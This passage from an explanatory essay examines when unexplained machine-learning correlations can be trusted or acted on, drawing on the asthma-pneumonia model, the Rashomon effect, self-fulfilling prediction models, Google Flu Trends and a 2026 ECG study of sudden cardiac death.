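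Fan, Han and Liu distinguish chance correlations from genuine but unintended ones, which may come from selection bias or measurement error. A shuffling test can separate the two. The researchers modelled the activity of one gene in 148 samples from prostate cancer patients, using 12,718 other genes, and measured how strongly those genes correlated with the model's errors. They then shuffled the records so that only chance correlations could remain. The original data had more strong correlations than the shuffled data, so chance could not account for all of them. Anyone with a computer can run this test on an unexplained pattern, but passing it does not rule out selection bias or measurement error.

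### Why the strongest findings shrink

*Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* describes Ioannidis's model as dividing hypotheses into true and false. But people who act on a pattern also need to know how strong it is, and patterns found by searching tend to look stronger than they are.

Suppose that skin cancer's true correlation with death is 0.10. A hospital with 1,000 records reports only features whose measured correlation is at least 0.14, a threshold set above the largest correlation that chance alone is likely to produce. Skin cancer will reach 0.14 about one time in ten, when chance raises the measured correlation. In those cases the measured correlation will average about 0.15, or 50% above the true value. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. It affects true patterns as well as false ones, and it is worst in small samples, where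 measured correlations vary more by chance.

New data not used in the search give a fair estimate. A second hospital would therefore measure about 0.10 on average, which should not count as a contradiction. But if it also required 0.14, it would usually report that the finding had failed to replicate. Held-out data no longer give a fair estimate once developers use them to choose among many models, because the best score will also be partly due to luck.

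Ioannidis argues that effects that are too large may be more likely to signal bias than an important discovery. He imagines a field in which no nutrient affects the risk of a certain tumour, but researchers have published findings that 60 nutrients each raise it by 20 to 40 percent. Those figures would measure only bias. When a feature that nobody had thought of turns out to be a model's best predictor, a leak or a shortcut is one of the first things to suspect.

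### Equally good models that use different features

Sometimes a feature is in a model only by chance. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) gives the example of choosing the best five of 30 variables for a prediction. There are about 140,000 possible sets, and many of them usually come within 1 percent of the lowest error. The sets differ on which variables appear to matter. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but give very different accounts of what happened.

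Breiman saw the effect in his own experiments. When he removed a random 2 or 3 percent of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same error on test data. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only its random starting point, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

Mullainathan and Spiess split their housing data into ten groups of about 5,000 homes and fitted a model to each, using a method that drops unneeded variables. Every model left out more than half the variables, but the models left out different ones, and few variables were consistently kept or consistently dropped. All ten models predicted about equally well. This happens because many variables can stand in for each other. A model that uses a home's floor area gains little from adding the number of rooms, and which of the two it uses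 may depend on small chance variations in the sample, a choice Mullainathan and Spiess compare to flipping a coin.

So if a pneumonia model uses skin cancer, its overall accuracy is weak evidence that skin cancer in particular matters. Another model, trained on next year's patients, might use age and outdoor work instead and do just as well. Similarly, the model that Mullainathan and Spiess fitted to their full training sample did not use the number of dining rooms, but that does not show that dining rooms are irrelevant to the price of a home. Testing on held-out data will not settle which model has the right features, because models can score the same on such data while processing the information in substantially different ways (D'Amour 2021, *Revisiting Rashomon*).

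Breiman suggested combining many competing models, which makes predictions more accurate and more stable. This helps less with deciding which features matter, because many different combinations may also fit equally well, as *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) observes. Some researchers instead look at every model that comes close to the best accuracy and measure how much each one relies on the feature. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) reviews this approach. If all the good models rely on skin cancer, it supplies information that no other feature in the data does. If many of them don't use it, no special explanation is needed for why one does. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds that where there are many good models, some are likely to be simple enough for people to understand.

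An unstable pattern can still be real. Floor area and the number of rooms both correlate with a home's price, whichever one the model uses. Researchers who want to know whether skin cancer correlates with death should test that directly instead of inferring it from the model's weights.

### What intuition adds

Specialists' intuition is an obvious source for the prior, but its reliability depends on how much relevant experience they have. A doctor who has treated hundreds of pneumonia patients with asthma has in effect already seen a lot of data on the subject, so it should take strong evidence to show that asthma protects them. The same doctor's intuition about skin cancer is much less reliable, and a better prior there is the share of similar features that have turned out to be real in similar data.

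Hypothetical numbers can show the difference between a pattern that specialists cannot explain and one that contradicts what they know. Suppose specialists cannot explain 60 of every 100 real patterns that computers find, and 90 of every 100 false ones. The lack of an explanation then has a likelihood ratio of 60 / 90, or 0.67. Suppose also that 2 of every 100 real patterns contradict well-established knowledge, compared with 30 of every 100 false ones. A contradiction then has a likelihood ratio of 2 / 30, or 0.07. The pattern discussed earlier had an 80 percent probability of being real after three independent tests, assuming the prior took no account of what specialists think. That probability falls to 73 percent if specialists merely cannot explain the pattern, and to about 21 percent if it contradicts what they know.

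The true figures will vary from field to field, but the first ratio is probably close to 1, because people explain false patterns almost as readily as true ones. Breiman describes showing Colorado judges a decision tree that predicted delays in criminal cases, with one branch that singled out District N as slow. Afterwards he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (Malik, 2020) points out that the tree could not show this, because it would have looked the same if, for example, the district had fewer resources. The judge may have been right, but the pattern seemed explained only because it matched what the judge already believed.

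How much a contradiction with existing knowledge counts against a correlation also depends on how reliable that knowledge is. Ioannidis cites evidence that expert opinion is extremely unreliable, and warns that prestigious researchers may use peer review to suppress results that refute their own. Specialists can therefore share a false belief for a long time. It also matters exactly what the knowledge contradicts. What doctors know about lungs is strong evidence against the claim that asthma protects people from pneumonia, but much weaker evidence against the claim that patients with asthma died less often in one set of records.

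Malik argues that even a model that used astrological data would be perfectly valid by the standards of machine learning if it reliably predicted events in new cases. Someone who gave astrology a prior of one in a million would need five independent positive tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 16, to reach even odds. Long before that, it would be sensible to look for a more ordinary explanation. A star sign indicates roughly when in the year a person was born, and so whether they were among the oldest or the youngest in their class at school. That age difference could produce a real correlation even if the stars have no effect.

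A low prior is therefore a reason to ask for more evidence, and evidence is useless only if the prior is zero. Moonesinghe and colleagues recall a 1999 editorial in *Nature Genetics* that called for reports of a link between a gene and a disease to include either a replication in an independent sample or physiological evidence of what the gene variant does. Under that rule, a link that nobody could explain could still be published if it was replicated.

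## When is prediction enough, and when is the cause needed?

A correlation can be real and still be a bad reason to act. The best-known example is the pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, but if a hospital had sent them home for that reason, some would probably have died as a result.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to find out which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home, where care is cheaper and usually more comfortable. For *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, they used records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11 percent of whom died. Clinical experts chose 46 features with a known or suspected link to death, such as age, asthma, blood pressure and X-ray findings. The researchers trained models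 to predict death on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

Researchers compared eight methods, including a neural network and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. They selected the patients each model rated most likely to survive and counted how many had died. When they selected about 30 percent of the patients, fewer than 1.5 percent of those selected had died, for every model. The error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

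One of the methods produced if-then rules, such as that a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 is at high risk (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*). Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) reported in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that this method had also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general.

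Their explanation is that hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate to below the average. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher. None of the 46 features recorded treatment, so the benefit of intensive care appeared in the models as a benefit of asthma.

The explanation is plausible but rests on the account by Caruana and colleagues, who don't give figures for how many asthma patients went to intensive care. Neither of the two 1990s papers mentions the asthma rule. But the danger doesn't depend on every detail of the account, because if asthma patients survived thanks to any kind of hospital care, sending them home would have deprived them of it.

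The neural network was the most accurate model. Its AUC was higher than logistic regression's by about 0.02 on the main dataset and by 0.09 (0.86 versus 0.77) on the project's other dataset. The team still judged it too risky to use on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, such as removing the feature or retraining the network without asthma patients, but they couldn't see what else the network had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have classed them as safe to send home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single visible weight that the team could set to zero or reverse.

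Caruana and colleagues went back to the main dataset with a newer kind of model that is both accurate and readable. The model has a curve for each feature, showing how many points each value adds to or subtracts from a patient's risk, and it sums the points. It also includes ten pairs of features whose effects depend on each other. The points are log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds of dying), so an average risk of 10 percent is about −2.2 points. Being under 50 subtracts about 0.27, which lowers that risk to 7.8 percent, and being 86 adds about 0.35, which raises it to 13.6 percent. The model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest.

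It learned that asthma lowers risk, as the earlier models had. This doesn't count as a replication, because the patients were the same. The curves also showed other odd patterns, for which Caruana and colleagues suggest explanations:

| Pattern in the model | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|
| Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lower the risk. | These patients may get earlier and more aggressive care, like those with asthma. |
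| Risk is lower if nobody measured urea in the blood. | Doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. |
| Risk does not change between heart rates of 40 and 120. | The data contain no heart rates in this range, because the people who compiled them recorded normal values as 0. |
| Risk jumps at age 67. | Retirement may change people's activity, insurance and readiness to see a doctor. |
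| Risk jumps again at 86. | Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be an artefact. |
| Risk falls after 100. | There are too few patients of this age to be sure, or people who live this long may be unusually hardy. |

The researchers confirmed the explanation for heart rate by looking at the data. The other explanations are guesses, and some of the patterns they try to explain may not be real.

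In a 2017 talk, Caruana argued that even a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, is unsafe until a human expert can understand and edit it. Expert review would protect patients from the asthma rule, which any doctor would question. It would help less with the jump at 86, and less still with the weight on skin cancer, because doctors have no intuition about it. Even with asthma, doctors could tell that the weight had the wrong sign, but they couldn't work out the right value from the records, since every patient in them had been in hospital.

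### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions need only a forecast. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two people. One sees clouds and has to decide whether to take an umbrella, so she only needs to know how likely rain is. The other faces a drought and has to decide whether to pay for a rain dance. A forecast won't help her, because she needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

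They express the difference in an equation. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of a small change in the action on the payoff is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term is the direct benefit or harm of the action, with the outcome held fixed. It usually depends on what the outcome will be, so estimating it requires a prediction. The second term, which requires causal knowledge to estimate, is how much the action changes the outcome multiplied by how much the outcome matters.

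An umbrella has no effect on the weather, so its second term is zero. If you would give $1 to avoid carrying one and $5 to stay dry, taking the umbrella is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 20 percent. Any reliable predictor of rain is enough for this decision, even an aching knee whose link to rain nobody can explain. For the rain dance, the first term is zero, because the dance is worth nothing unless it brings rain.

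Deciding whether to send a pneumonia patient home requires a causal estimate as well as a prediction, because hospital care affects whether the patient survives. Suppose two patients each have a 1 percent risk of dying if admitted. At home, the first would have a 1.5 percent risk and the second, who has asthma, a 15 percent risk. A model trained on hospital patients correctly predicts a 1 percent risk for both if admitted. But admitting 100 patients like the first would prevent half a death on average, compared with 14 deaths for 100 patients like the second.

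The 1997 paper states the assumption that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, and Ambrosino and colleagues list the same assumption as a limitation. A trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home would provide the ideal data, but Cooper and colleagues rejected this as unethical because some severely ill patients would be treated at home. They suggested instead giving the model to a random half of doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

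*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) later used data on 2,287 patients, including some treated at home. Such data help but don't fully solve the problem, because doctors had chosen whom to send home. An asthma patient at home was probably less ill than one in hospital.

The asthma correlation would be good enough for a different task, such as forecasting how many of a hospital's pneumonia patients will die next winter. The forecast could count asthma as a sign of lower risk, as long as the hospital's doctors kept treating asthma patients the same way.

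Kleinberg and colleagues' main example of an umbrella decision in medicine is hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within a year gains little from it. They used 3,305 features from earlier insurance claims to predict which of 98,090 older Americans who had the operation in 2010 would die between one and twelve months afterwards. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them. Overall, 4.2 percent of patients died in the period they studied, compared with 24 percent of the tenth of held-out patients with the highest predicted risk. For the riskiest 1 percent, the paper gives 56 percent in its text and 43.5 percent in its table.

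The researchers estimate that if surgeons operated on eligible patients of average risk instead of the riskiest tenth, the United States would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for patients who would benefit. The change would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. Whether it is worth making depends on how much a year of pain matters, which can't be determined from the forecast.

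A surgeon could use an unexplained predictor to decide who gets a hip replacement. If skin cancer predicted death within a year of the operation, the surgeon would not need to know why to conclude that patients with skin cancer have less time to enjoy a new hip. But the decision still rests on the causal assumption that patients at higher risk of death don't gain more from the operation for each month they live. The researchers looked for signs that they might, and found that physiotherapy, joint injections and doctor visits for joint pain did not vary significantly with predicted risk.

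Inspections are an even simpler case where prediction is enough. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) imagine a city where 5 percent of homes contain dangerous lead. Even if only 30 percent of the homes a model flags contain it, inspectors who follow the model would find 30 hazards in every 100 visits, instead of the 5 they would find by visiting homes at random. An inspection doesn't affect whether a home contains lead, and it shows whether the model was right before anyone starts expensive repairs.

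Deciding what to do about a problem requires more information than deciding where to look for it. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a student whom a model flags as unlikely to finish school on time. The cause might be a difficult course, bullying, illness, transport or family duties, and each calls for different help. A school could use an unexplained predictor to decide which students to talk to first, but it would have to ask them what was wrong.

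Predictions can be very valuable when they fit the decision. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found that each produced large benefits at no net cost to the public. They conclude that governments should spend more on developing and testing such tools, but not necessarily that they should expand these ones.

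### When acting on a pattern changes it

Even when a decision needs only a forecast, the correlation behind it has to hold after decision-makers start using it. It can fail if people change the feature without changing the outcome. Suppose employers start to prefer applicants who use Firefox, because Cornerstone found that Firefox users stay in their jobs longer. Once applicants learn this, they can easily install Firefox. Those who would have left early still will, so the browser no longer helps predict who will stay.

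Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) formally distinguish improvement from gaming in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. They assume that a person with features x chooses the change a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x), where f is the model's score and c is the cost of the change. They then compare the average true outcome, such as skill at work, before and after people respond to the model. The model has encouraged improvement if that average gets better, and gaming if it doesn't.

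Their main example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects, which are programs that volunteers write and share. When applicants learn this, they contribute more. If contributing makes people better programmers, the company gets better applicants. But if good programmers just tend to contribute more, it gets the same applicants with longer lists of contributions. The original correlation could be identical in both cases, so the company can't use it to predict which result it will get.

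Plausible stories are a poor guide here too. Miller and colleagues mention that the evidence suggests rewarding employees for punctuality is not a good way to raise productivity, although it sounds like one. They prove that designing a scoring rule that encourages improvement requires solving a causal inference problem, whether or not the designer calls it that.

However, a feature can encourage improvement without being a cause. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, but students who want a better mark will study if studying is easier than cheating. Some features, such as a history of skin cancer, are hard to change, and few people would fake them. People also can't game a feature unless they know or guess that it affects the decision.

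Gaming comes up often in debates about regulating credit. In *Stories, Statistics, and the Regulation of Alternative Data*, Kesari and Verstraete (2025) argue that people should investigate whether borrowers really do it and whether it harms them, for instance by getting them loans they can't repay.

A decision can also help bring about the outcome that the model predicted, which makes a harmful model look accurate. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will live for six months, and treats only those with good prospects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better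 to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it was helping.

Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and treats them all with radiotherapy. Sixty patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survive for six months, which gives the model an AUC of 0.60. The hospital then stops treating fast-growing tumours, and only 20 of those patients survive. Radiotherapy never helped patients with slow-growing tumours, so 60 of them still survive. Twenty more patients die within six months under the new policy, but the AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

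Conversely, a useful model can appear to fail because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model identifies people with a 30 percent risk of a heart attack, compared with 10 percent for everyone else, and doctors give the high-risk group a drug that lowers their risk to 10 percent. If the groups are the same size, the AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would withdraw it, even though it was preventing 20 heart attacks in every 100 high-risk patients.

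A rise or fall in AUC after a hospital starts using a model doesn't by itself show whether patients are better off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simple case with one yes-or-no feature, where doctors had previously treated either everybody or nobody. In their simulations, harmful models that still looked accurate occurred with quite ordinary treatment effects, and in some the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

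A similar result holds for calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual rates. If a model predicts a 30 percent risk of death for a group of patients, and the group's death rate is 30 percent both before and after doctors start using the model, using it has made no difference to that group.

The failure would have been easier to notice in the asthma case. If hospitals had sent asthma patients home, more of them would have died, the prediction of low risk would have been wrong, and the AUC would have fallen. But only some patients had asthma, so the fall might have been small, and it would have come only after the deaths.

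Finally, the conditions behind a correlation can change. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and that by early 2013 they were more than double the official figures.

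Part of the problem was that some search terms matched the flu data by chance. The developers had compared 50 million terms with just 1,152 data points to find the best matches, and had to remove terms about high school basketball, which is played in winter, when flu is also common. The service also missed the start of the 2009 flu pandemic, which did not begin in winter. Lazer and colleagues also blame changes that Google made to its search engine, such as suggesting further searches to people who had looked up their symptoms. These changes led more people to search for flu even when flu had not become more common.

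Estimating flu from searches is an umbrella problem, because searching for flu doesn't cause it and a health department can order vaccines without knowing why people search. Knowing why would still have helped the developers predict which changes to the search engine were likely to break the correlation. Without that knowledge, people who rely on a correlation have to keep checking it against actual outcomes. In this case they could, because official figures arrived about two weeks later. Lazer and colleagues found that simply projecting those older figures forward gave better estimates than Google's service.

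### Would causal models remove the problem?

Causal models estimate what would happen if somebody acted, so they are better than purely predictive models for decisions about actions meant to change the predicted outcome. But using them doesn't eliminate findings that nobody can explain.

Suppose a company installs Firefox on the computers of a random half of its new staff, and those employees stay 15 percent longer. With enough staff, this would show that the browser caused them to stay longer. The company could sensibly install it for everybody, even though nobody would know why it worked. Selbst and Barocas are right that a cause can be as strange as a correlation. Doctors already prescribe some drugs that work by unknown mechanisms. But the company would lack a good way to judge whether the effect would also occur in another country, or after the next browser update.

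Causes are also hard to find in existing records. Two of the eight methods in the 1990s pneumonia project were designed to discover causal relationships. One found signs that hidden variables were affecting the data, so the researchers used it only to choose nine features for an ordinary logistic regression. Treatment was certainly missing from the data, but a method like this can't identify which variables are missing.

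In practice, requiring a causal explanation may produce only a plausible story. Kesari and Verstraete observe that the "causal" factors in credit scoring, such as the length of someone's credit history, have often been strong correlations with a persuasive story attached. They imagine a model that finds a link between breakfast and repaying loans. Somebody could then suggest that coffee drinkers are more alert and so pay their bills on time, but a lender who accepted this explanation would know no more about the cause than before.

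People who reply this way also tend to confuse the effect of an action with the reason a feature predicts the outcome. The causal term in Kleinberg and colleagues' equation covers only the effect of the action. Suppose skin cancer predicts death from pneumonia, and a hospital is considering closer monitoring for patients who have both. It could monitor a random half of them more closely and compare the number of deaths. If fewer of the monitored patients died, the hospital would have a good reason to monitor them all, even if nobody ever found out why skin cancer predicts these deaths.

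## How can an unexplained predictor be investigated?

Knowing why a feature predicts death would help show where the pattern will hold and what could make it fail, though a surgeon may not need to know the reason. Researchers can look for it by running tests that distinguish between possible explanations, and by trying to visualize what the model responds to. A 2026 study of sudden cardiac death did both.

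In sudden cardiac death the heart stops pumping without warning, usually because its electrical rhythm has broken down. An implanted defibrillator can shock the heart back into rhythm, but doctors have to know beforehand who needs one. They rely mainly on the ejection fraction, an ultrasound measurement of how much of the blood in its main chamber the heart pumps out with each beat. Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* reports that many people who die suddenly had a normal result or never had the ultrasound, and that most defibrillators implanted because of a low result never fire.

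Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues looked for a better sign of sudden cardiac death risk in the electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap ten-second recording of the heart's electrical activity (*An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, *Nature*, June 2026). They trained and tested an ordinary neural network on more than 440,000 ECGs from roughly 180,000 Swedish patients, matched to death certificates.

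*Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (Patient Care Online, 2026) reports that the network flagged 2.2 percent of patients as high-risk, and that their yearly rate of sudden cardiac death was 7.0 percent. A low ejection fraction, measured by ultrasound, identified 1.9 percent of patients, whose yearly rate was 4.6 percent. Among 10,000 patients, the network would therefore flag 220, of whom about 15 would die suddenly within a year and about 205 would not. The ultrasound would flag 190, of whom about 9 would die suddenly in that time.

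Of the patients the network flagged, 86.1 percent had no low ejection fraction on record. Many of them had never had the ultrasound that measures it. In the data behind the first version of the paper, 78 percent of the ECGs came from patients with no recorded measurement. But the ultrasound also missed some patients at risk. Among patients with a normal result, the network identified a group whose yearly rate of sudden death was 6.4 percent.

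Other researchers had already trained networks for this task. *An ECG-based artificial intelligence model for assessment of sudden cardiac death risk* (Holmstrom, Chugh and colleagues, 2024) used ECGs recorded from 1,796 people in and around Portland, Oregon, before their hearts stopped. Obermeyer's team did more to find out what their network had detected.

### A lockbox, two countries and a placebo

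*Nature* also published the *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' objections to the first version and the researchers' replies. It describes how the researchers guarded against fooling themselves. They randomly divided the Swedish patients into groups of 30, 30 and 40 percent, and kept each patient's ECGs together so that the network could not score well by recognising patients it had been trained on. They trained the network on the first group and produced all their early results on the second. They kept the last 40 percent in what they call a lockbox, which nobody on the team had opened.

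While the paper was under review, they told the editor that they would retrain the network on the first 60 percent in exactly the same way, freeze it, and then open the lockbox, and that they would understand if the result changed the decision to publish. The AUC on the lockbox data was 0.872, compared with 0.837 on the second group before the retraining. A network that had mostly learned coincidences would have done much worse on new patients. The increase may simply come from training on twice as much data.

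The lockbox patients came from the same Swedish region as the others, so a local shortcut would have worked on them too. The researchers also ran the network, without adjusting it, on data from a large American health system and a Taiwanese hospital. Neither place had data that matched the Swedish death certificates, so the researchers tested the network's predictions against a somewhat different outcome in each.

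| Data | Outcome | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden (lockbox) | Sudden cardiac death, according to the death certificate | 0.872 |
| United States | A dangerous rhythm of the heart's lower chambers, according to the medical record | 0.822 |
| Taiwan | Cardiac arrest caused by a disturbed rhythm, according to a hospital registry | 0.767 |

One reviewer called these comparisons "forced" and suggested moving them to the supplement or dropping them. The American outcome was only a substitute measure of sudden death, and the Taiwanese patients, who had come to an emergency department, were very different from the Swedish population. The researchers added warnings but kept the results. They argued that every measure of sudden death is flawed, so it helps that the network can predict several of them. For example, some cardiologists who had seen the work distrusted death certificates but trusted the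 detailed case reviews from Taiwan.

These results are good evidence against some shortcuts. If the network had learned a quirk of how Swedish doctors fill in death certificates, it should have failed to predict heart rhythms in America. But the Taiwanese test included fewer than 100 cardiac arrests, and the network could still have relied partly on a habit that hospitals in all three countries share.

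The same reviewer found it odd that, in the first version, the model predicted dangerous rhythms better in America (AUC 0.792) than in Sweden (0.743), since models usually do worse outside the place where they were trained. The researchers replied that risk varies more among American patients, which makes them easier to rank. The standard deviation of the predicted risks was 4.1 percentage points in America and 0.9 in Sweden. They also suggested that American hospitals record these rhythms more fully because insurers pay more when they are present. They tried to check this but found only a handful of Swedish patients with a record of wearing a portable heart monitor.

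If the second explanation is right and American doctors mostly monitor patients who already look ill, the network could score well partly by recognising who looks ill, because those are the patients whose dangerous rhythms get recorded.

Another reviewer asked how a hospital would decide whom to flag. The first version had flagged the riskiest 1.8 percent in each country, which requires knowing how risk is distributed there. The researchers instead applied the Swedish cut-off, a predicted risk of 4 percent, to the American data. It flagged 22.6 percent of the ECGs, and the yearly rate of dangerous rhythms in this group was 10.9 percent. The ranking still worked in the American data, but an American hospital using this cut-off would have to follow up about one patient in five.

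Next, the researchers ran what they call a placebo test, after the dummy pills in drug trials. Some hearts stop for reasons other than a disturbed rhythm, and a defibrillator is little use against those. If the network had only learned to spot people in poor health, it should predict both kinds of cardiac arrest about equally well. Its AUC was 0.59 for the arrests without a disturbed rhythm, compared with 0.77 for the others. The uncertainty range for the lower figure, 0.54 to 0.66, excludes the 0.5 expected from guessing, so general ill health may contribute a little. A network that relied on a shortcut specific to rhythm problems could also pass this test. For instance, it might recognise the effect of a drug that doctors prescribe for irregular heartbeats.

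A reviewer noticed another possible problem in the Swedish data. As predicted risk rose, sudden deaths rose faster than recorded dangerous rhythms, which might mean that many of the riskiest patients were dying of something a defibrillator couldn't treat. The researchers replied that these patients may have died before anyone could record the rhythm. In a simulation, they reproduced the pattern by having doctors test the riskiest tenth of patients only about 10 percent less often. This shows that their explanation is possible but not that it's correct. The paper mentions both explanations.

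### Morphing a heartbeat

By this point the researchers had good evidence that the prediction was more than a coincidence, but they still didn't know what it was based on. The usual tool, a saliency map, highlights the parts of the ECG that affected the score most. It can show a cardiologist which wave mattered, but not what is wrong with it.

So the researchers trained a second network to draw heartbeats, which the podcast Code & Cure identifies as a variational autoencoder. This type of network compresses each heartbeat into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the heartbeat from the list. Changing the numbers slightly produces a slightly different heartbeat that still looks real. The researchers started with a real low-risk ECG, changed the numbers in the direction that raised the first network's risk score, rebuilt the heartbeat, and repeated this until the score was high. Played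 in order, the heartbeats show a low-risk ECG gradually turning into a high-risk one.

The second network restricts the changes to realistic ones. If the researchers had altered the ECG directly, they might have raised the score with changes too small to see, like those that make a model classify a picture of a dog as a cat.

Cardiologists already knew many of the changes in these films as signs of risk, which suggests that the method works. But no one had described one of the changes as a sign of risk before, although cardiologists have studied ECGs for more than a century. It appeared in aVL, one of the ECG's 12 leads, each of which records the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. In that lead, the end of the main spike became slurred, meaning that the line fell away less sharply.

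A reviewer was surprised that one lead would matter so much, and asked whether the result would survive a repeat. The researchers said that aVL had stood out in several runs. They then expressed the slurring as two simple numbers that describe how abruptly the line changes, and calculated them for every lead. In most leads, these numbers predicted sudden death about as well as they did in aVL. The researchers also trained 12 new networks, each on a single lead. Their AUCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.82, with aVL in the lower half at 0.79, compared with 0.84 for the network that used all 12 leads. The researchers wrote that this had challenged their beliefs. The change is easiest for people to see in aVL, but the information is spread across the whole ECG.

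The slurring also explains only part of the network's performance. Each of the two numbers had an AUC of about 0.58 in aVL, far below the network's 0.84. A cardiologist who learned to spot slurring would therefore have one useful clue but could not reproduce the network's predictions.

Another reviewer suspected that the new sign only reflected one that cardiologists already measure, a tilt in the overall direction of the heart's electrical activity, which tends to occur along with slurring in aVL. The researchers put both into the same regression, along with heart rate and other standard measurements. One standard deviation more slurring in aVL went with an increase of 0.10 percentage points in the yearly risk of sudden death, compared with 0.08 for the tilt. The average risk was about 0.5 percent. So the slurring does seem to add predictive information, but only one of the two numbers that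 describe it in aVL was clearly linked to sudden death after adjusting for the other measurements.

### What the heart study has not proved

The researchers propose that fine scarring throughout the heart muscle breaks up the electrical signal as it travels, which would slur the spike and could also set off a fatal rhythm. This would also explain why the information is spread over all 12 leads. Some of the high-risk patients had MRI scans, which showed subtle, diffuse scarring. But doctors choose whom to send for a heart scan, so these patients may not be typical. Obermeyer told Scientific American that the link is preliminary and that nobody has yet confirmed it with biopsies. The researchers labelled it as speculation after a reviewer asked them to.

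No one has shown that defibrillators would help the people the network flags. Patient Care Online reports that high-risk patients who already had a defibrillator were 54.4 percent less likely to die suddenly than expected. But doctors had selected those patients, and a reviewer of the first version found it strange that having a defibrillator was associated with more sudden deaths among the other patients, but fewer deaths overall. The researchers explained that doctors give defibrillators to people they believe are likely to die suddenly, and are often right. They also tried their method on patients with a low ejection fraction, for whom randomised trials have measured the benefit, and got a similar result. This makes the 54.4 percent figure more credible, but the researchers say that only randomised trials can determine whether the flagged patients would benefit.

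Sumeet Chugh, one of the researchers behind the Portland model, told Scientific American that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose candidates for a defibrillator. In the project's next phase, clinicians will notify people with high-risk ECGs and offer them a patch that monitors the heart continuously, according to HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026). The patches could show how these people's hearts behave before a problem occurs.

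Outsiders can't yet repeat the whole study because the researchers have not released the trained network. When a reviewer expressed disappointment about this, they replied that they were unsure how European privacy law would apply to the network. But anyone with a collection of ECGs and death records can calculate the two slurring numbers and check whether they predict sudden death. Turning part of a network's prediction into something measurable lets other people test that part without the network.

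### Faces in a courtroom

Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the heart study, had already used morphing with Jens Ludwig to study judges. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), they trained a network to predict from a defendant's police photograph whether a judge would jail the defendant before trial. The photograph alone accounted for up to half of the variation in the judges' decisions that an algorithm could predict.

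Ludwig and Mullainathan then morphed faces to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail, showed people the results in pairs and asked what differed. People noticed that the faces with a lower predicted chance of jail looked better groomed. A second round, designed to find something other than grooming, showed that defendants with heavier, fuller faces were also less likely to go to jail. Race and other demographic traits did not explain either pattern, and neither did the facial features that psychologists had already studied.

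This method relies on people to name the difference, which the heart researchers could do themselves. The network had learned to predict judges' decisions, so the finding is about judges and doesn't show whether well-groomed defendants are safer to release. Even as a finding about judges it is incomplete, since a well-groomed defendant may be more likely to have a job or a fixed address, and the judge may have been responding to those.

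### Teaching eye doctors what a network sees

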